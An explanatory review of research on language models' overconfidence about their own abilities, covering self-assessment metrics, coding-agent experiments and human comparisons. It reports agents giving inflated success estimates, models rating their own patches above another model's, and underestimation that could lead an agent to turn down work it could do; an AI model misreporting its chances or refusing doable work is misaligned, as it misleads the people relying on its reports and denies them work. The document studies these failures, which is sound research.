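# Language models' overconfidence about their own abilities, and self-assessment prompts for finding missing ones

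## What it means for a model to assess its own ability

A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. An agent is such a model running in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter. A self-assessment is the model's statement of whether it can do a task, given as a probability or a yes or no. Some agent systems prompt the model for one at the start of every task to identify missing skills or tools before the work begins. But models usually overestimate their chances of success.

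Suppose a user gives an agent a link to a YouTube video and wants three facts that the narrator mentions. The agent can search the web and run code, but it has no tool for fetching transcripts, and its model reads only text. When the user asks whether it can do the task, it says yes, finds the video's title and description, and uses them to make up three plausible facts. *From Language to Action* (2026), a study of how to recommend tools to agents, considers a similar job, writing captions for YouTube videos, and lists titles, descriptions and transcripts as the material needed. Its catalogue includes two ready-made tools that supply transcripts or captions, so existing tools could fill the agent's gap. Whether the agent was wrong to say yes depends on what the user meant by "can".

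### Ability under a protocol

An agent that says it can download captions might be right if it has an hour and permission to install software, because it could write a short script to do so. The same agent would be wrong if it were allowed only one reply and no code. Capability therefore has to mean something like how reliably a model succeeds at a task under a stated protocol, which fixes the number of attempts, the tools it may use and the rule for a pass. Researchers measure this with repeated attempts.

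Whether a model should say it can do a task depends on how many attempts it gets and how many must succeed. A model that solves a task in 30% of independent attempts has a 0.30 chance of success with one attempt. If it gets three attempts and any success counts, the chance is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. If all three must succeed, because the user needs the same job done correctly every day, the chance is 0.3³, or just under 0.03. The model could fairly answer "Yes, I can do this" if one success in three attempts is enough, but not if it must succeed every time.

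The pass rule can also mislead. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early study of self-assessment from the AI company Anthropic, gives an example from the researcher Owain Evans in which a model is asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. About three quarters of the numbers in that range are composite, so a model that picks one at random will usually pass, even if it doesn't know what "composite" means.

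Ability usually refers to a kind of task rather than a single item, so assessing it means choosing which items to use and how to word them. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) formally defines a capability as present when the model's average score, over a range of questions and prompts, stays clearly above a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) also looks for a stable pattern across groups of similar items, because ambiguous wording, an unlucky sample or a fault in the program that reads the answers can each cause a failure on one item. Failing on one video therefore doesn't prove that an agent can't handle videos, and one attempt can't show that an estimated 70% chance of success was wrong.

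### What can be missing

A capability gap is something a task requires that the model, with its present tools, cannot reliably supply. In the video case, the gap could have different causes. The model may lack the knowledge or skill altogether. For example, the narrator might speak a language that hardly appears in the training data, so that the model never translates it correctly, however many times it tries. The model may also have the skill but apply it unreliably, such as when it extracts dates from a long transcript and gets one in three wrong. Or it may be capable of the task but lack a transcript tool, a password or a network connection.

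*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) distinguishes absent abilities from unreliable ones by the probability of success. Tasks with a probability of practically zero are out of reach, tasks above a chosen threshold count as reliably solvable, and those in between are unstable. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) can bring it out, and absent if only further training can supply it. The two classifications can differ because a model may score zero with one prompt and do well with a better one. A finding that an ability is absent therefore depends on how the model was tested.

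A missing tool is often easy to spot. The agent's instructions normally include a list of its tools, and a transcript fetcher is either on the list or it isn't. There are exceptions in both directions: the tool may be there and fail because this particular video has no captions, or a code interpreter may stand in for a tool that nobody listed. But at least there is a list. Nothing comparable exists for skills. No line in the instructions tells the model how often it misreads dates, and only repeated attempts can establish that. (The same goes for tool necessity, the question of whether a given model needs an external tool to answer a given query reliably.)

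An outside observer can tell the kinds of gap apart by experiment. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, breaks tasks into steps that depend on one another and measures success on a step under three conditions. "Natural capability" is the success rate when the researchers supply nothing, "intrinsic capability" the rate when they supply correct versions of everything the step depends on, and "resilience capability" the rate when they supply corrupted versions. For the video, measuring intrinsic capability would mean pasting the true transcript into the prompt. If success then rises from none in ten to nine in ten, the missing transcript caused nearly all the failures. If it rises only to five in ten, the model's skill at the task is also unreliable, and building a transcript fetcher will fix only half of the failures. Pasting in a false transcript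 would show how far bad input misleads the model.

People would like a model's assessment of its own ability to be reliable, because asking for it takes one question, while measuring the ability directly takes dozens of runs per task.

### Estimates before and after an attempt

The timing of a self-assessment question matters as much as its wording. A model can make an in-advance estimate, before attempting the task, or an after-the-fact estimate, once it has produced an answer or finished its work. Only an in-advance estimate can lead an agent to look for a tool before it starts, yet much of the research on overconfident models concerns after-the-fact estimates. For example, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, had five models judge answers they had already given and found that the models overestimated the probability of being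 correct by 20% to 60%. This result makes overconfidence before an attempt more plausible, but the study did not measure it.

It can be hard to separate a model's advance estimate of whether it can solve a task from its confidence in a solution it has already worked out. Many recent models write out hidden reasoning before they reply, and on a short task they can solve the problem there before giving their "advance" estimate. To prevent this, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, set the reasoning allowance to zero when they asked models about single-step coding tasks.

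Kadavath and colleagues introduced two labels that later work still uses. One of them, P(True), is an estimate made after the model has answered a question. A new prompt shows the model the question and the proposed answer and offers two options, true and false, and the researchers read off the probability that the model assigns to "true". Without worked examples in the prompt, these probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly sat near 50%. Adding examples helped. Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them also helped, though less for code and multi-step arithmetic than for short answers. The researchers also noticed that models were worse at judging their own answers than other people's, partly because their own seemed more plausible to them. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) has since isolated that effect in chat models,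 which express more confidence in their own answer than in the identical answer from a user, whether or not the answer is right.

P(IK), the probability that "I know", is a model's estimate of whether it can answer a question, made without seeing a proposed answer. For each question, Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers from the model at normal randomness and used the fraction that were correct as the true value to predict. They then added a small extra output to the model and trained the whole model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. On trivia questions like those in its training set, their largest model was quite good at separating what it knew from what it didn't, with an AUROC (defined below) of 0.864, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The same trivia-trained model scored only 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage,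 and its probabilities there were badly off.

One of the paper's examples is directly relevant to missing tools. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the largest model estimated an 18% chance that it knew the answer. The estimate rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, even though nobody had trained the model to take source texts into account.

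There are two reasons to be cautious about P(IK). First, a model could score well by learning which questions are hard for everyone, without knowing anything about itself. To check, the researchers took two models of the same design with different training data and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right. On average, each model gave about 0.47 to the questions that only it could answer and about 0.41 to those that only the other could. This gap of about six points is evidence of a little self-knowledge. Second, P(IK) as they built it requires special training and a separate output. They also tried training the model to state its confidence in words, in steps of 10%, but saw no major gains in early experiments and dropped the approach. An agent system that asks an off-the-shelf model "can you do this?" has neither the special training nor the 30 scored answers, so the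 encouraging results of 2022 may not apply to it.

For agents, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, extend the idea to P(IS), the probability that "I succeed":

P(IS) = P(an agent built on model M succeeds at task t | information I)

Fixing a bug, unlike recalling a capital city, takes a long run of file edits, commands and tests, any of which can go wrong, and P(IS) covers the outcome of the whole run. The kinds of estimate differ in the information I they use. Before the work, this information consists of the task description and a read-only view of the code. During the work it includes the steps so far, and afterwards it includes the finished change. The "I" in the name P(IS) is a little loose, because in the experiments the estimate comes from a separate agent built on the same model as the agent that does the work.

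### What "overconfident" can mean

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) found that psychology researchers had been using the word "overconfidence" for three different things. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, like a student who believes he got five quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is ranking yourself too high against others, like a student who thinks she came top of her class when half the others beat her. Overprecision is being too certain that a belief is accurate. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains a quantity such as the length of the Nile, the range contains the true figure less than half the time.

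Moore and Healy report that people overestimate their own scores on hard tasks but believe they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they underestimate their scores but believe they did better. So a model's inflated estimates of its own scores don't show that it also ranks itself above other models.

Overplacement, or ranking oneself too high relative to others, is hard to test in a model. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) has a model answer questions and estimate its confidence while playing a randomly chosen person, an expert or a layman, then compares the resulting overconfidence with the model's own. Because the same model plays every role, the comparison measures how it portrays people more than how it ranks itself against real ones. Placement would matter to a system that chooses which of several models gets a job, but an agent deciding whether to start a job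 needs a sound estimate of its own chances of success.

Overestimation and overprecision are harder to distinguish, because most studies ask how sure the respondent is about one answer at a time. Being too sure of an answer is then the same as overestimating the chance that it is correct, as Moore and Healy point out and *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats for models. Asking respondents to estimate their total score over a set of questions reduces the confusion. The distinction matters less for an agent about to start a task, because what it does next depends on its estimated probability of success, whatever the source of the error.

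Barkan et al. and Kaddour et al. both use "overconfidence" to mean overestimation, which is the amount by which a model's mean predicted success rate over many tasks exceeds its true success rate.

### Scoring the estimates

That single difference leaves a lot out, so studies usually report several measures. Here, p is the estimate on a task, and c is the outcome, which is 1 if the model solves the task and 0 if it fails.

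- Overconfidence is the mean of p minus the mean of c.
- Expected calibration error (ECE) starts by grouping tasks with similar estimates. Within each group it takes the gap between the average estimate and the actual success rate, ignoring the sign, and then averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0: of the tasks it rates at 70%, it solves 70%.
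- The Brier score is the mean of (p − c)². Lower is better, and answering 0.5 every time earns 0.25.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, meaning how well the estimates separate the tasks the model will solve from those it will fail. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen solved task got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half.

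Suppose two models each estimate their chance of success before attempting each of ten tasks, and each solves four. Model A's estimate is 0.8 for every task. Model B's is 0.9 for the four it solves and 0.7 for the six it fails.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate on the 4 solved tasks | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Estimate on the 6 failed tasks | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Overconfidence | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| ECE, grouping by stated value | 0.40 | 0.46 |
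| Brier score | 0.40 | 0.298 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |

A's estimates form one group with an average of 0.8 and a success rate of 0.4, so its ECE is 0.40. B's estimates form two groups. B solves every task it rates at 0.9, a gap of 0.1, and none of the tasks it rates at 0.7, a gap of 0.7, so its ECE is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.46. For AUROC, there are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of a solved and a failed task. B gives the solved task the higher estimate in every pair, while A gives both tasks the same estimate.

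B has a worse calibration error than A but is much more useful. Attempting only the tasks that B rates above 0.8 makes every decision correct. No cut-off helps with A, because any cut-off accepts either all ten tasks or none. The Brier score favours B because it rewards discrimination as well as calibration.

ECE also depends on how the estimates are grouped, which varies between papers. Kadavath and colleagues sort them into ten bins with equal numbers in each. With only ten tasks, each task gets its own bin, and the ECE becomes 0.56 for A and 0.46 for B, which reverses their order. Larger samples reduce this effect, but ECEs are still hard to compare without knowing their binning rules.

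Gemini 3 Pro behaved much like Model A in the tests by Kaddour and colleagues. Before attempting a set of coding tasks, it estimated its chance of success at 99% on average, but it solved only 22% of them. Its overconfidence, ECE and Brier score were all 0.77, and its AUROC was 0.53. When a model gives nearly the same estimate for every task, the first three measures provide mostly the same information, and only AUROC shows that the estimates carry almost no information about which tasks will fail.

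Lowering every estimate by the same amount corrects only calibration. If Model A estimates 0.4 for every task, its overconfidence and ECE fall to zero and its Brier score falls to 0.24, but its estimates still don't distinguish the tasks it will complete from the ones it will fail. Kaddour and colleagues found this when they told reviewing agents to look for bugs before estimating. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by almost the same amount on successes (0.11) as on failures (0.12), so its calibration improved but its discrimination did not.

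Model B's advantage also depends on choosing the right cut-off, which can't be done from its estimates alone. Suppose a success earns one dollar, a failure loses one, and declining a task earns nothing, as in one of Barkan and colleagues' experiments. With a cut-off of 0.8, B earns four dollars. But at these payoffs any task with better than even odds is worth attempting, and B's estimates never fall below 0.7. An agent that believes them will attempt all ten tasks and lose two dollars, as it would with A. Setting the cut-off at 0.8 requires a record of how B's earlier estimates turned out.

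## How far models overestimate themselves before single-step tasks

Advance estimates are simplest to test on tasks that a model finishes in one reply, such as writing a short function or answering a question. Most models tested on these tasks overestimated their success before starting, though by widely varying amounts. In one comparison with people, the overestimates ranged from about 4 to about 45 percentage points, and two Claude models underestimated themselves.

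### Predicting success on 1,140 coding tasks

Barkan and colleagues used BigCodeBench, a benchmark of 1,140 Python tasks. Each task describes a function the model has to write, including its inputs, its outputs and the libraries it should import. They gave every model each task in two separate prompts. In one, they told the model not to solve the problem and asked how likely it was to succeed in a single attempt, as a percentage with no other text. In the other, they asked it to write the function.

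The researchers also warned the models in the prediction prompt that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". They wanted careful estimates but avoided telling the models to guard against overconfidence, which might have lowered every estimate without making any of them better informed. If an agent system's prompt is just "can you do this?", with no such warning, the model's estimates may be even higher.

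The experiment covered models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. The newest were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. All of them predicted a higher success rate than they achieved, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail (AUROC above 0.5). These models are all at least a year old, and newer ones have since replaced them.

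The researchers had expected more capable models to predict their own success much better. They ordered the models in each family by their average score on four benchmarks. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with each increase in capability, and AUROC appeared to rise. The Llama and GPT models showed no trend in either measure. But most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models, so some of the improvement only brought Claude models closer to the level of the other families.

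A fall in overconfidence doesn't by itself show that models know their abilities better. A model that predicts 90% for every task becomes less overconfident whenever its success rate rises. The rise in AUROC is stronger evidence because better coding alone doesn't guarantee it, but the trend covers only a handful of models from one company.

The paper plots each model's success rate and overconfidence but doesn't give the numbers. Counts in its appendix do put limits on the success rates. Before GPT 5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 came out, there were 271 tasks that every tested model solved and 193 that none did, so each of those models must have solved between 24% and 83% of the tasks.

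The counts also affect how to read the AUROC results. On 464 of the 1,140 tasks, about 41%, all of those models had the same outcome. As with P(IK), a model could therefore score fairly well just by recognising tasks that are hard for everyone. That is good enough for deciding whether to attempt a task, but less useful for finding out what a particular model lacks, since recognising that a task looks hard doesn't identify a missing skill.

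### Why the researchers switched off hidden reasoning

Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning allowance to zero for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5, Claude Opus 4 and GPT 5.1 so that the models couldn't solve a task in hidden reasoning before predicting the result. The prompt also allowed only a number in reply, which left no room for visible reasoning. The experiment therefore measured snap judgements, which limits how far its results apply to agents, since agents often reason before they act. A model that could first list what a task requires, without solving it, might estimate better or worse, but we can't tell which from this experiment.

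The models may also have overestimated themselves because the prompt asked about "a single attempt" without mentioning that they would have to answer without reasoning. A model that normally reasons at length might have estimated its usual performance fairly, then failed because it couldn't reason. This can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt in the researchers' second experiment did rule out reasoning and the models still overestimated themselves. In the third experiment, which left reasoning on and used tasks too long to solve in hidden reasoning, the reasoning models predicted their success no better than the others.

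An agent hardly needs an advance estimate for tasks as short as these, because it can write the function, run it and look at the result. Advance estimates matter more when an attempt is slow, expensive or hard to undo. The coding experiment is therefore useful mainly because it shows that models overestimate themselves even in the simplest case.

### How models compare with people

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) gave people and chatbots the same tasks and asked both how confident they were. Three of the five studies included estimates made before the task. In the first, participants guessed what 20 hand-drawn sketches depicted. In the second, they answered 22 trivia questions about whether a true figure was more or less than a given one, such as whether more than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in 2024. In the third, they answered 30 similar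 questions about athletes' grades, course ratings and bookstore prices at an unnamed university, so nobody could look up the answers.

In each study, participants did three to five practice items and then learned the correct answers. They predicted how many items they would get right in the main round, completed it without feedback, and then estimated how many they had got right. The sketch study had 164 people and 30 runs of each model, and the others had 110 people and 100 runs of each model. The averages were as follows.

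| Task | Participant | Predicted before | Actually correct | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
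| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| 30 university questions | People | 18.0 | 15.5 | 16.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 22.7 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.8 | 16.7 | 20.2 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18.9 | 19.3 | 20.3 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 18.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 |

The models' average predictions were too high in eight of ten cases. Gemini 1.5 Flash made the worst prediction, that it would get half of the next 20 sketches right, although it had just guessed five practice sketches, seen the right answers, and must have got most of them wrong. Both versions of Claude Sonnet underestimated themselves, Sonnet 3.5 by two questions and Sonnet 3.7 by less than half a question.

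People seem better than most of the models on these averages, partly because their individual errors cancel out. On the trivia questions, people's predictions were off by 3.5 questions on average, but some guessed too high and others too low, so the group average was almost exactly right. ChatGPT-4o's predictions were off by about the same amount, 3.4 questions, but nearly always in the same direction. The models' advance predictions were typically off by less than people's in six of the ten comparisons, by about the same amount in one and by more in three. So an individual person's prediction of their own score is not obviously more reliable than a model's.

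The practice round makes everyone tested look a little better at assessing themselves than they would without it. An agent starting a new job usually has to assess itself with no practice or feedback.

After the main round, people lowered their estimates on all three tasks. Their new estimates were closer to their true scores on the sketches and slightly closer on the university questions. On the trivia questions they lowered them too far, to an average below the 11 correct answers they could expect from tossing a coin. The ChatGPT and Gemini models raised their estimates, by as many as four sketches, though ChatGPT-4o's barely moved. Claude Haiku 3.5 got closer to its true scores on both of its tasks by lowering its estimates, and Sonnet 3.5 got closer by raising an estimate that had been too low. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel's news story from Carnegie Mellon University, where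 the researchers work, therefore goes too far in reporting that only the humans appeared able to adjust.

Cash and colleagues also found that models could separate their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as people. On the sketches, the AUROC was 0.79 for people, 0.76 for ChatGPT-4 and 0.74 for Gemini. On the trivia questions, it was 0.50 for people, no better than chance, and ranged from 0.48 for Haiku to 0.65 for Sonnet among the models. On the university questions, people and models all scored between 0.52 and 0.58.

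These AUROC scores are sometimes better than people's, but they don't measure advance estimates. Participants rated their confidence in each guess after making it. Their only advance estimate was a total for a whole round, which can't show which items they expected to get wrong. Barkan and colleagues, who had no human participants, cite these scores as similar to their own, but the comparison is loose because their models gave a separate estimate for each task before attempting it.

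### Confidence before and after answering

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, whose persona experiments came up earlier, compares the two timings directly. It tested three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B) on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. The paper proposes a method called Answer-Free Confidence Estimation, in which one prompt shows the model ten questions and asks how many it can answer correctly, from 0 to 10. A separate prompt asks for the answers.

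The closest alternative was a quiz prompt, which had the model answer the ten questions and then estimate how many it had got right. Both methods produce a score out of ten, so the main difference is whether the model answers the questions before it estimates its score. The researchers also tried the more common method of asking for an answer and a confidence level together. The table shows the calibration error (ECE) in percentage points, averaged over nine combinations of subject and level.

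| Model | Answer and confidence together | Ten answers, then an estimate | Estimate without answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |

(The paper's own summary column swaps the averages for GPT-4o and Claude. Its headline 58.4% reduction for GPT-4o is really Claude's, and GPT-4o's error fell by about 43%.)

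Estimating without answering reduced the error for all three models, most of all for Claude. Some other methods came close. Asking Claude for several guesses with a probability for each gave an average error of 16.3 points, and reading the probability that Llama assigned to its chosen answer gave 15.1. The answer-free method has the advantage of needing only an ordinary prompt. However, it produces one number for a batch of ten questions, which is less useful to an agent that has to decide about a single job. Results were similar with batches of five, but the researchers did not report trying batches of one.

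Producing an answer seems to raise a model's confidence in it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports results for four-option questions with exactly one correct option, so the model's confidence in all four should add up to 100%. When the prompt presented each option as the model's own answer, the total was about 198% to 315%, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. When the prompt attributed the options to the user, the total was lower but still far too high, at about 135% to 243%.

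The title of Sun and colleagues' paper makes it easy to cite for the claim that agents overrate their abilities, but all its estimates were made after the model had answered, not before it tried. Sun and colleagues prompted the model to think through a yes/no question step by step, choose an answer, explain it and list the facts behind it, and only then to give the probability that the answer was correct.

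The researchers measured models' confidence in their answers to 10,000 questions generated from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. They combined facts so that the models would have to reason and were unlikely to have seen the questions in training. GPT-3.5 got 35% right and OpenAI's o1 got 73%, yet their average confidence was almost the same, at 94% and 95%. GPT-4o got 63% right with 94% confidence. The two small Llama models had similar results. Llama 3.1 8B got 63% right with 86% confidence, and Llama 3.2 3B got 61% right with 94% confidence. On 2,000 of the questions, people got 66% right with an average confidence of 70%.

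The models' confidence did contain some information, within a narrow range at the top of the scale. In the researchers' fitted line for GPT-4o, accuracy fell from about 80% at 100% stated confidence to about 54% at 90%, so when the model stated 90% confidence, it was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

None of these gaps can be used as a measure of advance overconfidence. For the models in the answer-free experiment, after-the-fact estimates were more inflated than advance ones, so Sun and colleagues' figures would probably exaggerate advance overconfidence. Claude Haiku 3.5 was an exception in the study by Cash and colleagues, where its estimates improved after the task. No fixed correction converts one kind of estimate into the other.

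### Easy questions, hard questions and assigned roles

The models in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* showed a weaker version of the human tendency to overestimate scores on hard tasks and underestimate them on easy ones, because their confidence changed too little with difficulty. When Claude 3 Sonnet gave its answers and confidence together, it got about 90% of high-school biology questions right with a calibration error of 2 points, and 29% of expert physics questions right with an error of 56 points. Its confidence must have been roughly the same on both, between 80% and 90%. A model that always reported about 90% confidence would also have had a small error on biology, so that result alone doesn't show good calibration.

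When the models estimated their performance without answering the questions, GPT-4o's confidence followed difficulty more closely, while the estimates from Claude and Llama stayed fairly flat. Estimating without answering also led to underestimation on easy material. On college biology, Llama-3-70B got 90% of the questions right either way, but its calibration error rose from 1.4 points to 17.1 when it didn't answer first. A model that scores 90% can overestimate itself by at most 10 points on average, so some of that error must be underestimation. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the same work, found that larger models underestimated themselves on simple tasks, while small ones were overconfident at every level.

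Models can underestimate themselves on hard questions too. The researchers also tested GPT-4o on 100 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that it usually got wrong. When it answered and stated its confidence together, it was 87% confident on average and 31% correct. When it estimated its score before answering, it predicted 25% and got 36% right. An agent that underestimated itself like this would sometimes turn down work it could do, or look for a tool it didn't need.

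Some models' estimates were also well calibrated when they forecast real events. In the two studies by Cash and colleagues that had no advance estimates, participants predicted American football results or Oscar winners and then estimated how many of their predictions would be correct. ChatGPT-3.5 estimated that it would get 67.1% of the football games right and got 66.4%. Gemini 1.0 Ultra's average estimate was 6.13 correct Oscar predictions out of nine, which matched its average score. The samples are small (nine weekly runs for ChatGPT and 15 runs for Gemini), but they show that a language model's estimate of its own score isn't always inflated.

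*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim research report, found that recent models had some ability to act on their confidence in their own knowledge. How well they did depended on whether a question tested facts or reasoning, and whether it was multiple choice or short answer. The report links the effect of format to each model's tendency to act over- or underconfidently. A model may therefore underestimate itself on questions in one format and overestimate itself on the same material in another.

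A role that has nothing to do with the task can also change a model's predictions. In the persona experiments, the three models from 2024 predicted higher scores when they played an expert and lower ones when they played a layman, although their actual accuracy hardly changed. Llama and Claude also predicted lower scores when they played a woman than when they played a man, while GPT-4o showed almost no difference. Agent builders often begin their instructions by telling the model that it is an expert in the task. If current models respond to roles in the same way, that instruction will raise the model's estimate of its chances without improving its work.

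## How the estimate changes during long tasks and after failures

A poor estimate at the start would matter less if the agent corrected it as it worked. An agent fixing a bug reads code, tries changes and gets error messages, all of which are evidence about whether it will succeed. Past failures are evidence too. But in most experiments, this information moved models' estimates up or down without making them much better at telling which attempts would succeed. The two main exceptions were agents doing long web searches, which judged their chances much better at the very end, and some models that learned to turn down work after failures that cost them money.

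### Before, during and after a bug fix

Kaddour and colleagues had three models, among the best available in early 2026, attempt 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. The average solution changes 107 lines across about four files, and an agent may work on one task for 15 minutes.

The estimates came from a second agent built on the same model. The researchers asked it for an estimate before the work began, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through, and once the patch (the set of changes to the code) was finished. The second agent could never run the code, because the researchers didn't want it to see test results. The table shows the average estimate at each point, with the AUROC in brackets.

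| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks actually solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| Finished patch | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
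| Finished patch, told to find bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

After seeing the finished patch, the models still overestimated their success by 34 to 55 percentage points. Gemini's estimate was 22 points lower than its extremely high initial one, while GPT's and Claude's estimates hardly changed.

All three models' estimates separated successes from failures slightly, but not significantly, better before the work than after it, even though the later estimates drew on strictly more information. The 95% confidence interval for GPT's AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and Claude's intervals are just as wide. If the timing made no difference, three independent models would all do better before the work about one time in eight. The safer conclusion is that seeing the patch gave no clear benefit.

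In one of the paper's examples, the task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Beforehand, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success and named the main risk, which was getting the exact name of a Chromium option without an outside reference. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible solution draws the reviewer's attention away from the difficulty of the task. The estimating agent had already identified a specific gap that a documentation search might have filled, though a single case can't show how often that happens.

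Asking a second model doesn't obviously help. For 87% of the tasks, the three models agreed before the work on whether the attempt would pass, counting an estimate above 50% as a predicted pass, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

### Doubt in the middle of a task

The estimates fell steadily during the work. Between the first and last checkpoints, Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% to 17%, below its true success rate. Its estimate fell on 97% of tasks, and GPT's fell on 71%. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet".

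The agents grew doubtful just as readily when a job was going well as when it was going badly, so their doubts would be little help to an operator deciding whether to stop a run early or call in a person. At every checkpoint, the average estimates for successful and failed runs were within five points of each other. Claude's estimates fell further on tasks it went on to solve (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points), so stopping the runs with the biggest drops would have cut off a slightly larger share of the successful runs than of the failed ones. Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but that result is based on only 22 successes.

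The mid-task figures also show that a model's calibration error can fall while it gets worse at telling its successes from its failures. Halfway through, Claude's overconfidence was down to 10 points and its calibration error had fallen from 0.31 to 0.19, but its AUROC had also fallen, from 0.62 to 0.52. The calibration error fell because Claude's average confidence was dropping and had come close to its true success rate.

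Claude's average estimate then rose from 17% near the end of the task to 61% for the finished patch. The set-up probably explains much of this increase. The mid-task prompt asked the agent to consider whether the worker showed signs of confusion, and included all the false starts as evidence. The final reviewer saw a clean patch without the steps that led to it.

### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

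Kaddour and colleagues also tried a different prompt for reviewing the finished patch. They told the agent that its job was to find problems, rather than asking it whether the patch was correct, and had it estimate the chance of success only after it had looked for them.

On a task for the book catalogue OpenLibrary, a patch made a sensible-looking one-line addition to a list of data fields. The ordinary reviewer rated its chance of success at 85%. The bug-hunting reviewer traced the data further, found that a later function would drop the new field, and rated the chance at 25%. The patch failed. Across all the tasks, the new prompt reduced the share of failed patches that reviewers rated at 70% or higher from 72% to 45%, but it raised the cost of each review from $0.23 to $0.52.

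The researchers compared how far the estimates fell for patches that worked and for patches that didn't, to check whether the prompt uncovers real bugs or only makes the reviewer more pessimistic. If it uncovers real bugs, the estimates should fall further for the patches that didn't work.

GPT's estimates fell by the same amount on successes and failures. Gemini's fell by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and Claude's by 8 and 16. This suggests that these two models found some real bugs, but the differences could still be due to chance (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude). Claude's AUROC with the bug-finding prompt was 0.64, no better than it achieved by reading the code before any work began.

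For GPT, a statistical correction called Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated probabilities to observed success rates, brought the calibration error down to 0.01, compared with 0.30 with the bug-finding prompt. Because the correction keeps the estimates in the same order, the corrected figures are a fair guide to how many patches will work but are very little help in predicting which ones will.

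Taking the lower of the before and after estimates reduced GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32. Taking the higher one gave GPT its best AUROC, 0.68, but also its worst overconfidence.

In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini reviewed each other's patches. On average, GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. GPT's patches did succeed more often in the main experiment, though its ratings still look like favouritism. Both models overrated both sets of patches, so a preference for their own work can't be the main cause of their overconfidence.

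### Estimates after every tool call

Barkan and colleagues asked for estimates much more often. In their third experiment, ten model configurations from OpenAI and Anthropic worked through 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a related benchmark of real software issues. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and after each one it estimated its chance of resolving the issue with the calls it had left. It gave a final estimate after submitting its work. The researchers told the agents that some tasks might be impossible and that they were being graded on the accuracy of their estimates, not on success.

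All ten models still overestimated themselves. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average during the tasks, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the agents got to know each task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Four of the ten (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT 5.1 with reasoning switched off) were significantly better at separating successes from failures at the end than after the first tool call.

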